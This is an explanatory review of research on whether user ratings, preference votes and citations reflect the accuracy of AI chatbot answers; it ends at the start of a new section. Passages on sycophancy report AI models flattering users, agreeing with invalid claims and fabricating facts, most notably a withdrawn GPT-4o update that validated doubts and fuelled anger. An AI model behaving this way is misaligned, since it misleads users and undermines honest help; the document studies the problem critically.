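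Participants checked a tenth of the answers, so the checked answers would have to differ by about 2.7 points to account for the whole gap of 0.27 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with valid citations would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. More plausibly, the 87 people who saw random citations happened to be less trusting than the 110 who saw valid ones. The gap would no longer be significant with the wider margins of error.

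According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. The only direct test compared the checked answers with random citations (7.55) to answers without citations (7.73) and found no significant difference. The study's design supports the claim better than this test does, because someone who never looked at a citation's address could not know it was random and should have found it as reassuring as a valid one.

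The 9.8% figure probably overstates how often Ding's participants checked sources, because moving the mouse over a citation number showed only an address, and reading the page took a further step. Some of the mouse movements may also have been accidental, which could help explain why 58% of participants with five citations were counted as checking at least once, compared with 25% of those with one. Zheng's participants opened sources much more often, but they had been told to compare each answer with a list of requirements, which gave them a reason to look that Ding's participants lacked.

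### Why people who check trust an answer less

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues' theory suggests that people check because they already doubt the answer. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. However, they describe the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked citations, which sounds as if checking lowers trust.

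Doubt can fully explain why checked answers get lower ratings, even if checking changes nobody's mind. Suppose a reader doubts 20 of 100 answers and rates them 6, and accepts the other 80 and rates them 8. The reader then checks half of the doubted answers and one in twenty of the accepted ones, without changing any ratings. The 14 checked answers average 6.6 and the 86 unchecked ones average 7.8. Even if checking reassured the reader enough to add half a point to each checked answer, those answers would average 7.1, still below the unchecked ones.

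Differences between people and between questions could have the same effect. Men, political liberals and people in cities checked more often. Ding and colleagues adjusted for those characteristics, but not for general scepticism. They also found no significant change in how checkers rated the next few answers they saw, even after checking a random citation. With fewer than 200 checks, a modest change would be easy to miss. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks, for instance by showing the cited passage to half the participants.

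### Source passages, confidence scores and warnings

In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) made answers much easier to check. Workers could expand a panel to see the full paragraph behind an answer, with the relevant parts highlighted and a link to that section of the web page. Answers also came with a score for the system's confidence and, if flawed, a warning about their limitations. The team ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2023 and January 2024, a few months after its study of planted errors.

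The 160 workers each rated ten answers. Some answers were sound, while others contained factual errors, gave only one side or covered only part of the question. The explanations consisted of a source passage, a confidence score and a warning, which were either all correct or all faulty. When they were faulty, the source passage was the opening of a Wikipedia article on the general topic and did not support the answer, the confidence score was reversed, and the warning was irrelevant.

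Faulty explanations made workers rate answers as less useful, but had no significant effect on how correct or how factual the answers seemed. The confidence score may account for much of the drop in usefulness, since workers rated the confidence explanation significantly lower when it was faulty, while faulty sources and warnings made no significant difference to the ratings of those explanations. Sixty-four workers each received ten answers with passages that did not support them, and none mentioned a mismatch in their comments. They seem to have accepted passages that were on the right topic, even though they could open the text with one click.

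Workers noticed some flaws in the answers. The quality of an answer significantly affected their ratings of its correctness, but not of its factuality, completeness or fairness. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users cannot detect factual errors or bias, which is a stronger claim than this mixed result supports.

Answers without explanations got the highest ratings for usefulness, whether or not the answers were sound. The researchers suggest that reading explanations isn't worth the effort, or that explanations make people more critical. But only 32 workers saw answers without explanations, and each worker saw just one of the experiment's ten versions, so a few generous workers among those 32 would raise the average only for answers without explanations. The analysis doesn't account for differences between workers, so its p-values are probably too low.

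### Votes on answers with more citations

Preference votes come from people with real questions, but nobody assigns citations at random, so any link between citations and votes may have another cause. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,650 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Users typed in a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search side by side, and could vote for the better answer. The 13 models included versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar.

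The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn contests between pairs into a ranking, and added features of the answers to it. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ(x_A − x_B)

Researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly features of an answer, such as its number of citations, go with winning a vote against another answer, while accounting for the general strength of each chatbot. They standardized the differences in each feature. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one standardized unit ahead on citations would win about 55% of the votes.

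To test whether the citations had to be relevant, Miroyan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims, each with the page cited for it. The model then read each page and labelled it as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting citations had a γ of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while the γ for contradicting citations was not significant. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

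That is a reasonable reading, but the votes are consistent with others. Longer answers make more claims and so have more citations of every kind, and users of the site also preferred longer answers (γ = 0.334). Miroyan and colleagues describe their estimates for length and for citations separately, so irrelevant citations may seem to appeal to users partly because they appear in longer answers. Some of the pages labeled "irrelevant" were also loosely related to the claim, or the answer had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the page. A user who opened such a page might not object. The analysis excluded pages that the software could not fetch, so it shows little about broken links.

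An answer probably contains few contradicting citations, which makes their effect hard to estimate from 800 conversations, so the result for them doesn't mean that users ignore them.

This kind of labelling can also measure citation support itself, either as a share of citations or as a share of statements. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, six of them have citations, and five of those citations support their statements. Then the support rate is 83% of citations (five of six) but only 50% of statements (five of ten). A chatbot can raise the first rate by citing less. Neither rate measures how many of the ten statements are true.

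### Which sources voters favoured

Miroyan and colleagues also grouped the cited websites by type. With the number of citations held constant, answers won slightly more often if they cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (γ = 0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly less often if they cited Wikipedia or similar sites (−0.071). Each of these effects would change the chance of winning an otherwise even contest by less than two percentage points.

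The pattern doesn't reliably show whether people value a source's reputation. When the researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or that the user wanted recent news. In one case, an answer about sport that cited Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information. Likewise, a forum thread may be the best available source on a software fault. To isolate the effect of reputation, an experiment would have to attach different publishers' names to the same passage.

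Researchers looking for scientific papers seem to judge reputation more conventionally. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four scientists to spend an hour each with several AI search tools. The scientists complained that ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes cited blogs or media articles, which they considered less trustworthy than papers. Four people are too few to measure a preference, but their complaint illustrates how the audience and the task affect which sources look reputable.

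### When researchers vote

SciArena works much like Search Arena, but its questions are about scientific literature and its voters are researchers. The first phase had 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models in a contest received the same 30 passages from papers, and each wrote an answer with citations. The website removed headings, bold type and bullet points so that formatting would not influence the votes. By January 2026, SciArena had collected 20,832 votes on models including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

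Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of model as Miroyan and colleagues and used o4-mini to label the citations. In the table, the percentage beside each γ is the share of votes that an answer would win against an otherwise equal answer that is one unit lower on that feature.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
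| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

Researchers gave little credit for the number of citations alone. They tended to choose answers with more supporting citations and reject those with more irrelevant or contradicting ones. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because each study standardised its features on its own data and used a different model to apply the labels. SciArena also combines irrelevant and contradicting citations, so a strong dislike of contradictions could account for some of the negative figure. These differences probably don't explain the whole contrast, because the figures for irrelevant citations have opposite signs.

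Researchers may have penalised bad citations without opening them. SciArena shows each paper's authors and year in the text, so a specialist can often tell that a paper is about something else. A specialist may also reject an answer because they recognise that a statement is wrong. If wrong statements more often have citations that don't support them, the citations will appear to be the reason the answer lost the vote. In a sample of 100 answers chosen for being poor, Zhao and colleagues found that conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common faults. The problem therefore persists in models from 2025, but this sample can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary answers.

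### More varied citations, but fewer of them

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. This seems to contradict the table, but the difference comes from what the analysis holds constant.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

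diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 3 if each goes to a different source and 0 if they all go to the same one.

They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a researcher picks answer A over answer B. Its fixed effects are the average effects, across all votes, of differences between the two answers in diversity, number of citations, age of the cited papers, length, and how much of the content was absent from the other answer. Its random effects let particular AI models, pairs of models, subjects and types of question depart from those averages. For example, voters in one subject may care more about citations than voters in another, and one model may win often for reasons unrelated to these features.

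With everything else held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Content that the other answer lacked raised it by 4.2 points. The effects of length and the papers' age were not significant.

These controls matter because the features usually rise together. A strong model may write clearer explanations and also cite more papers, so votes for clarity look like votes for citations. A longer answer has room for more citations and more content. Most importantly, an answer with more citations usually cites more different papers. If an analysis doesn't control for variety, its estimate for the number of citations combines the positive effect of variety with the negative effect of repetition, and the two largely cancel out. That could explain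 why Zhao and colleagues found an effect close to zero.

The finding about more citations holds diversity constant, so it is mostly about repeated citations, which clutter the text without adding evidence. Suppose two answers about coral bleaching have the same content and draw on the same six papers, but one cites each paper once and the other cites each paper twice. Their diversity is equal, but researchers would be slightly less likely to choose the answer that cites each paper twice. The finding doesn't suggest that an answer would do better with fewer sources.

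Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the statements, so a preference for varied citations does not necessarily reflect careful checking. They also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. These models favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, so a judge can evidently prefer them on appearance alone.

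In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral training, the results for diversity and number were in the same directions. The answers ended with reference lists, some of which did not match the citation numbers in the text. These annotators were significantly less likely to choose an answer with more mismatches. Readers can find mismatches without outside knowledge, as they can repetition or a broken task requirement.

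### Why some studies find an effect and others don't

The errors study by Łajewska and colleagues found no significant effect of sources on any rating, but this is compatible with Li and Aral's result. Li and Aral estimated an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, well below the errors study's upper limit of 0.15 for perceived accuracy. If the true effect were 0.07, an experiment with 960 independent ratings would detect it only about one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take nearly 6,000 ratings. Even with more than 14,000 ratings in the two groups Li and Aral compared, the randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.030.

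Workers in the errors study who opened an invalid source also had a reason to mark the answer down, whereas Li and Aral changed at most one link in an answer. Ding's larger effect of 0.17 standard deviations is slightly above the upper limit for perceived accuracy in the errors study, but its margin of error includes effects as small as Li and Aral's. People may also respond more to citations on questions they chose themselves, though no experiment has varied that separately.

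Citations seem to have a stronger effect on votes in Search Arena than in the experiments, but the setups differ. Most of the experiments compared answers with and without sources, and each participant saw one answer at a time. In Search Arena, both answers usually had citations and appeared side by side, so voters could easily notice that one had nine and the other three. The answer with nine may also be better, since a chatbot that reads more pages can cover more of the question. For example, of two versions of the same Sonar model, the one set to retrieve more web content won 63.9% of its contests and the other 57.6%, but the first also wrote longer answers as well as citing more sources. The votes can't show how much of its advantage came from the citations.

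Voters' expertise is the most likely reason why support mattered in SciArena and not in Search Arena, but the two also differed in other ways. SciArena's sources were all scientific papers, their authors' names were visible, and the two models worked from the same passages. Search Arena's users asked about everything from market analysis to fictional characters, and fewer than a fifth of their requests were simple factual lookups. Lay users might also become choosier if they saw each source's name and the sentence that was supposed to support the claim. The orange highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment is a reason to expect this, although it explicitly marked statements that lacked support. The unnoticed Wikipedia passages in the explanation study are a reason to doubt it, because people there had to work out for themselves whether a statement was supported.

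## What satisfaction ratings and preference votes measure

Voters in Search Arena gave irrelevant citations about as much credit as supporting ones. Library researchers met the same easy contentment decades earlier. From the 1970s onwards, many of them treated users' satisfaction as the best measure of a computer search, on the grounds that only the user knows what they need. But studies of library catalogues and databases kept finding people who were happy with poor results. Lancaster and colleagues, for example, found that students and academics searching CD-ROM databases retrieved only about a third of the most important items, yet were usually satisfied. In 1993, Applegate called this kind of misplaced satisfaction a "false positive". (In the terms of signal detection theory it is a miss, because the user has failed to notice that something is wrong.)

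In a later experiment, 64 undergraduates looked for books in a university catalogue, half of them through a web page and half through an older text-only screen. Their satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they searched, but it did correlate with how easy to use (0.60) and how useful (0.71) they found the catalogue. The experiment was small, and all four groups searched fairly well, with average scores between 71 and 84 out of 100, so it doesn't show that people would be satisfied with a very poor search.

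Other studies found that satisfaction rose with some kinds of quality. In 1988, Saracevic and Kantor reported that it rose with precision (the share of retrieved items that are relevant) but not with recall (the share of all relevant items that the search retrieves). This is plausible because searchers can see irrelevant results but not the relevant items the search missed. Su, however, found that satisfaction did rise with recall.

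Soergel objected in 1976 that people give these ratings too early. He argued that a search system should help users succeed at whatever they wanted the information for, and that they can't judge whether it has done so when the results first appear. The museum visitor in the earlier example might likewise click thumbs up before finding the museum closed.

### What goes into a rating

A satisfaction rating for an AI assistant also depends on whether the user got anything done. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 conversations with TWIZ-v2, an assistant that guided Alexa users in the United States through recipes and do-it-yourself (DIY) jobs. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users gave one in just over 5,000 conversations, and the average was 3.44.

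| Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|
| User never started a task | 3.05 |
| User started a task | 3.84 |
| User completed a task | 4.17 |
| Recipes | 4.01 |
| DIY jobs | 3.72 |

Finishing a task probably pleases people, but people who already like the assistant are also more likely to keep working until they finish. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the help itself.

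Conversations about recipes also scored 0.29 points higher than those about DIY jobs, which the researchers attributed to better source material. If the share of recipe conversations rose from 50% to 70%, the average rating would rise by about 0.06 points without any change to the assistant. That increase is small, but developers often compare versions whose true difference is also small.

Ferreira and colleagues tested 39 features, and no single one explained much of the variation in ratings. How far the user had progressed through the task had the strongest correlation with the rating, at 0.26. Users who spoke at greater length gave slightly lower ratings (−0.14), possibly because they were frustrated and had to explain themselves.

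### Why users and outside annotators disagree

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether other people could tell from a transcript how satisfied the user had been. They chose 100 conversations, 20 at each rating from 1 to 5, and asked three annotators to rate them from the user's point of view. They then grouped all the ratings as negative (1 or 2) or positive (3 to 5).

The annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The Spearman correlation (ρ), which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items, was 0.70 among annotators and 0.24 between annotators and users. Since 60 of the 100 users had given a positive rating, an annotator who marked every conversation as positive would still have agreed with users 60% of the time.

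One reading is that the users' ratings are noisy. Someone might give a 1 because the smart speaker kept mishearing them over a running tap, or a 5 because they wanted to end the conversation. On this view, three people who read the transcript carefully and agree are a better guide to how well the assistant performed.

Alternatively, the annotators may have agreed because they all lacked the same information. The transcript doesn't show whether the user wanted to bake a cake or was trying out a new gadget, or whether the instructions made sense to someone holding a bowl in one hand. The annotators' agreement doesn't establish that their ratings were valid, just as it didn't for the raters who all believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

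A standard result about measurement gives a rough idea of how much noise the first reading requires. Random noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If the noise in each is independent, the limit is

maximum correlation = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If users and annotators were judging exactly the same thing, and the annotators' agreement of 0.70 is their reliability, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the users' ratings had a reliability of 0.24² ÷ 0.70, or about 0.08. A user who rated the same conversation twice would give two almost unrelated ratings. A reliability of 0.08 seems too low, so users and annotators were probably judging partly different things. Testing this directly would require the same users to rate a conversation again, which the study didn't ask them to do.

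The annotators were only about 0.3 points stricter than the users, which is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Their average rating for the sample of 100 conversations was 2.7, and the users' average must be 3.0 because the sample has 20 conversations at each user rating level. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that the annotators were stricter, but they overstate the difference by comparing 2.7 with 3.4, the users' average for all rated conversations.

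Neither the annotators nor the users could easily catch factual errors. An annotator who doesn't know the right oven temperature can't spot a wrong one in a transcript, and the user may give a rating before the meal is cooked and the error shows.

### What Arena votes reward

Preference votes avoid the problem that some raters are more generous than others, because voters compare two answers instead of scoring one. But each vote still combines many qualities into one choice. The best-known source of such votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, as they do in Search Arena. They can vote for one answer, declare a tie or reject both.

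*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) separates some of these qualities using about 128,000 English-language contests from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers fitted a model in which the value of an answer depends on its accuracy, its style, the AI model that wrote it, the question and the voter's tastes. The table gives the predicted share of votes for an answer that differs from its rival in only one respect, among voters with average tastes who don't reject both answers.

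| Difference from the other answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 9 | 53% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Worded tentatively | 48% |

Fradkin and colleagues conclude that accuracy has the largest effect on votes. This is true over the whole scale, but most of the effect is at the bottom, where answers are badly wrong. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues found that people noticed gross fabrications much more often than slight ones. Near the top of the scale, style can outweigh accuracy. According to the model, an answer that scored 7 would beat a perfect one with about 52% of the votes if it were one standard deviation longer, which in this dataset means roughly three times as long.

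A longer answer may be more complete, which the accuracy score doesn't measure, so voters who choose it aren't necessarily making a mistake. The table also depends on an AI judge that saw only the question and the answer. When a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. If the judge and voters both favor convincing answers, accuracy would look more important to voters than it is.

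Voters appear to differ in how much accuracy affects their choices, and the model estimates that 16% give it no weight. However, Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as coming from a different person, so they can't distinguish people who never care about accuracy from people who couldn't judge it on a particular question. Accuracy mattered less on questions where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win.

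### How reliable Arena votes are

Arena ranks models by their Bradley–Terry scores, as Miroyan and colleagues did for Search Arena, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested these predictions on 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that votes between closely related models were more one-sided than predicted. For example, results against other models suggested that Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests that had a winner.

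Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from choice theory. When two options are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ, so a small advantage counts for more. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of contests) than between unrelated models (35%). In the newer data, from 2025, similar wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did.

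Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the ranking is a fairly reliable summary of what voters prefer. But it isn't a ranking of accuracy, and it is an even weaker guide to whether a particular answer is accurate. In Fradkin's data, differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model.

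According to Bakshi and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues that introduced Arena showed that Arena's votes agree with expert judgement. But overall agreement can be high even if voters can't detect factual errors. Suppose a factual error decides which answer an expert prefers in 10% of contests, and voters pick at random in those. If they agree with the expert in 85% of the others, they will agree in 81.5% of all contests. To test whether votes track correctness, researchers would have to report agreement separately for contests in which a factual error decides the expert's preference.

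### What users know about their own needs

The best argument for asking users to rate answers is that they know what they wanted. An expert on Italian museums can check the opening hours but can't tell whether a visitor wants one sentence or a full itinerary. Fradkin and colleagues found that users' tastes differ widely. The average voter would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the version without the table, and 46% dislike emoji.

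To estimate how much these differences matter, the researchers simulated users choosing among answers from ten models. The baseline was always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Picking the answer an average user would like most beat the baseline 54% of the time, compared with 65% for picking the answer that suited the particular user's tastes. These figures are predictions from the fitted model, not new votes, but they suggest how much individual preferences can differ from the average.

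AI judges are poor at predicting how satisfied a particular user will be with a reply. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared AI judges' scores with the satisfaction ratings that 90 users had given to 6,474 replies in Chinese, on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. When the judges were given no information about the user, their scores correlated with the ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. A judge given a summary of the user's earlier ratings and conversations reached 0.36. Using one of the user's earlier ratings as the prediction reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from information about how generously each user rates.

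Many conversations also have no factual answer to get wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined 50 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with AI models and their preferences. Most were requests for recommendations, emotional questions, or broad questions about politics and morals. When someone asks which of two cities to visit, their satisfaction may measure the quality of the answer as well as anything else could.

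### When people want the truth and choose the error

People say they want accurate answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, followed by friendliness and helpfulness at 23%. Because participants wrote only about 40 words on average, many who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

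Participants didn't all mean the same thing by truth. Some wanted citations or the consensus of experts, others wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted views that experts reject. Even a voter who cares only about truth may therefore apply a standard that others would dispute. For example, one participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

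Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked the 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and most of the false statements were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

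The two cases show that people can prefer an answer with more errors, even though so many ask for the truth. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers don't report how many users could have chosen a more accurate answer. They also don't show whether the two users noticed the errors. The experiments on error detection suggest that they probably didn't. If so, they must have chosen for other reasons, as Hosking's raters may have done.

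### Agreement with the user

People can also approve of an answer because it flatters them or sides with their opinions. AI researchers call such answers sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and pointed to human preference data as a possible cause. If people vote for answers that agree with them, training on those votes will produce more agreement. Cheng and colleagues later compared preferred and rejected responses in four datasets and found that the preferred ones were only slightly more sycophantic.

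A response should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, recorded whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. They used an AI grader that matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of test items. The Meta team studied three datasets: HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful response; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from ordinary users; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

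| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More agreeable response won, excluding equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and say it is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. It is weak across all pairs mainly because the two responses in many pairs were equally agreeable. When one response was more agreeable, it won 59% of the time in two of the datasets, about the advantage that an extra standard deviation of length gives an answer in Fradkin's model.

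The Chatbot Arena results also fit the second part of their conclusion poorly. The researchers measured the gap between how often the preferred response agreed more with the user and how often it agreed less. The gap was 14.2 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim and 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship. Voters seem to have favoured agreement most strongly in a category where the user needed correcting. In the same category, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The paper reports only that each figure is based on more than 100 cases. With 100 cases, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

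The three datasets may differ because their raters had different tasks. An Arena voter has just typed the question and may feel criticised by a reply that disagrees. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF were asked to judge as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment was built to study differences in values. These results do not prove that raters preferred responses because they agreed with the user, since the more agreeable response might also have been clearer or longer.

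If users are usually right, votes for responses that agree with them will usually be justified, but a model trained on those votes may learn to agree even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy may also have causes other than votes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with no further training.

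### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also introduced newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

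OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and launched because of the users' response. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

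The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs ratings had led the model to please people at the expense of honesty, that fault would raise its score on a test based on the same ratings. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour against the company's principles, not by how much they enjoyed it.

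This account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, several changes were released together, and the company published no figures from the A/B test. User feedback also helped expose the problem after the release. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like Soergel's objection to early catalogue ratings, this implies that people may judge an assistant differently after they have seen the results of its advice, though later ratings help only if users have found out what was wrong by then.

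### Who clicks the thumb

Users give very few replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of an AI coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in spring 2025. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left a rating in 2% of conversations. TWIZ-v2 received a rating in 16.7% of conversations, probably because it asked users for one at the end.

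Users who rate replies may differ from those who don't. Ferreira and colleagues found that ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that users with strong feelings were more likely to respond. This can distort a score. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 replies satisfy the user and 1,000 don't. If satisfied users click thumbs up 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 3% of the time, the developer receives 45 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The approval rate is 60%, although 90% of the replies satisfied the user.

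A developer can still compare two versions if people's clicking habits stay the same. A new button or a reminder to leave feedback may change those habits, and therefore the score, even if the answers stay the same. Adjusting for clicking habits also can't reveal errors that nobody noticed, because the replies containing them are among the 9,000 that satisfied people.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what developers typed next, such as thanks or a complaint that the code still didn't work. An AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. Its labels matched those of two researchers in 75% of the cases they checked. This method provides about 13 times as much feedback as thumbs ratings, but it still measures how users felt. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct reply they don't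 understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### How many ratings it takes to see a difference in accuracy

Even if ratings had no other faults, they would be an inefficient way to find out which of two systems makes fewer errors. Suppose that users like a share *c* of correct answers and a smaller share *w* of wrong ones. If a system is wrong at a rate *e*, its overall like rate is

L = (1 − e)c + ew = c − e(c − w)

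If users treat two systems, A and B, in the same way apart from their errors, the difference between their like rates is

L_A − L_B = (e_B − e_A)(c − w)

The satisfaction gap is the difference in error rates multiplied by the difference in satisfaction between correct and wrong answers. Both differences are fractions, so their product is smaller than either.

Realistic values of *c* and *w* come from an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which participants liked 71.1% of genuine answers and 52.1% of slight fabrications. At those rates, if system A is wrong 5% of the time and system B 15% of the time, A's like rate would be 70.15% and B's would be 68.25%. B makes three times as many errors, but its like rate is only 1.9 percentage points lower.

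The number of ratings needed to detect this gap follows from a standard formula:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [L_A(1 − L_A) + L_B(1 − L_B)] ÷ (L_A − L_B)²

Here *n* is the number of ratings for each system, 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This makes *n* about 9,300, assuming that the ratings are independent. A checker who made no mistakes would need only about 140 answers from each system.

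| Error rates compared | Difference in like rates | Ratings needed per system | Perfect checks needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 1.9 points | about 9,300 | about 140 |
| 2% and 5% | 0.57 points | about 100,000 | about 590 |

The second row shows why ratings become less useful as systems improve. The better system still makes less than half as many errors, but so few answers are wrong that the two systems' like rates are almost the same.

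These figures may be optimistic because Nahar's participants knew that the answers might contain fabrications, so they probably noticed more errors than ordinary users would. In their errors study, Łajewska and colleagues estimated that an error lowers satisfaction by only 0.07 standard deviations. If that is right, distinguishing a system that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 15% of the time would take about 320,000 ratings per system.

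A large company can collect 9,300 ratings of each system. If users rated replies as often as Google's developers did, this would take about 1.5 million replies per system, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. But more ratings reduce only random error. Suppose system B, which is wrong 15% of the time, also has a warmer tone that raises its like rate by four points. B would then lead A by 2.1 points, and 9,300 ratings of each would probably be enough to make that lead statistically significant. The developer could correctly conclude that users prefer B, but not that B is more accurate.

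## Ways to make lay ratings say more about correctness

More ratings could not show the developer whether the warmer system B was more accurate than system A, because lay raters treat wrong and correct answers so similarly. The ratings are limited by H − F, the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Rater A in the earlier example flags 30% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, so the gap is 0.20. Researchers can widen this gap by giving raters evidence, asking narrower questions or pooling several raters. They can also leave correctness to experts or software, or measure the gap and correct for it.

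### Search results beside the answer

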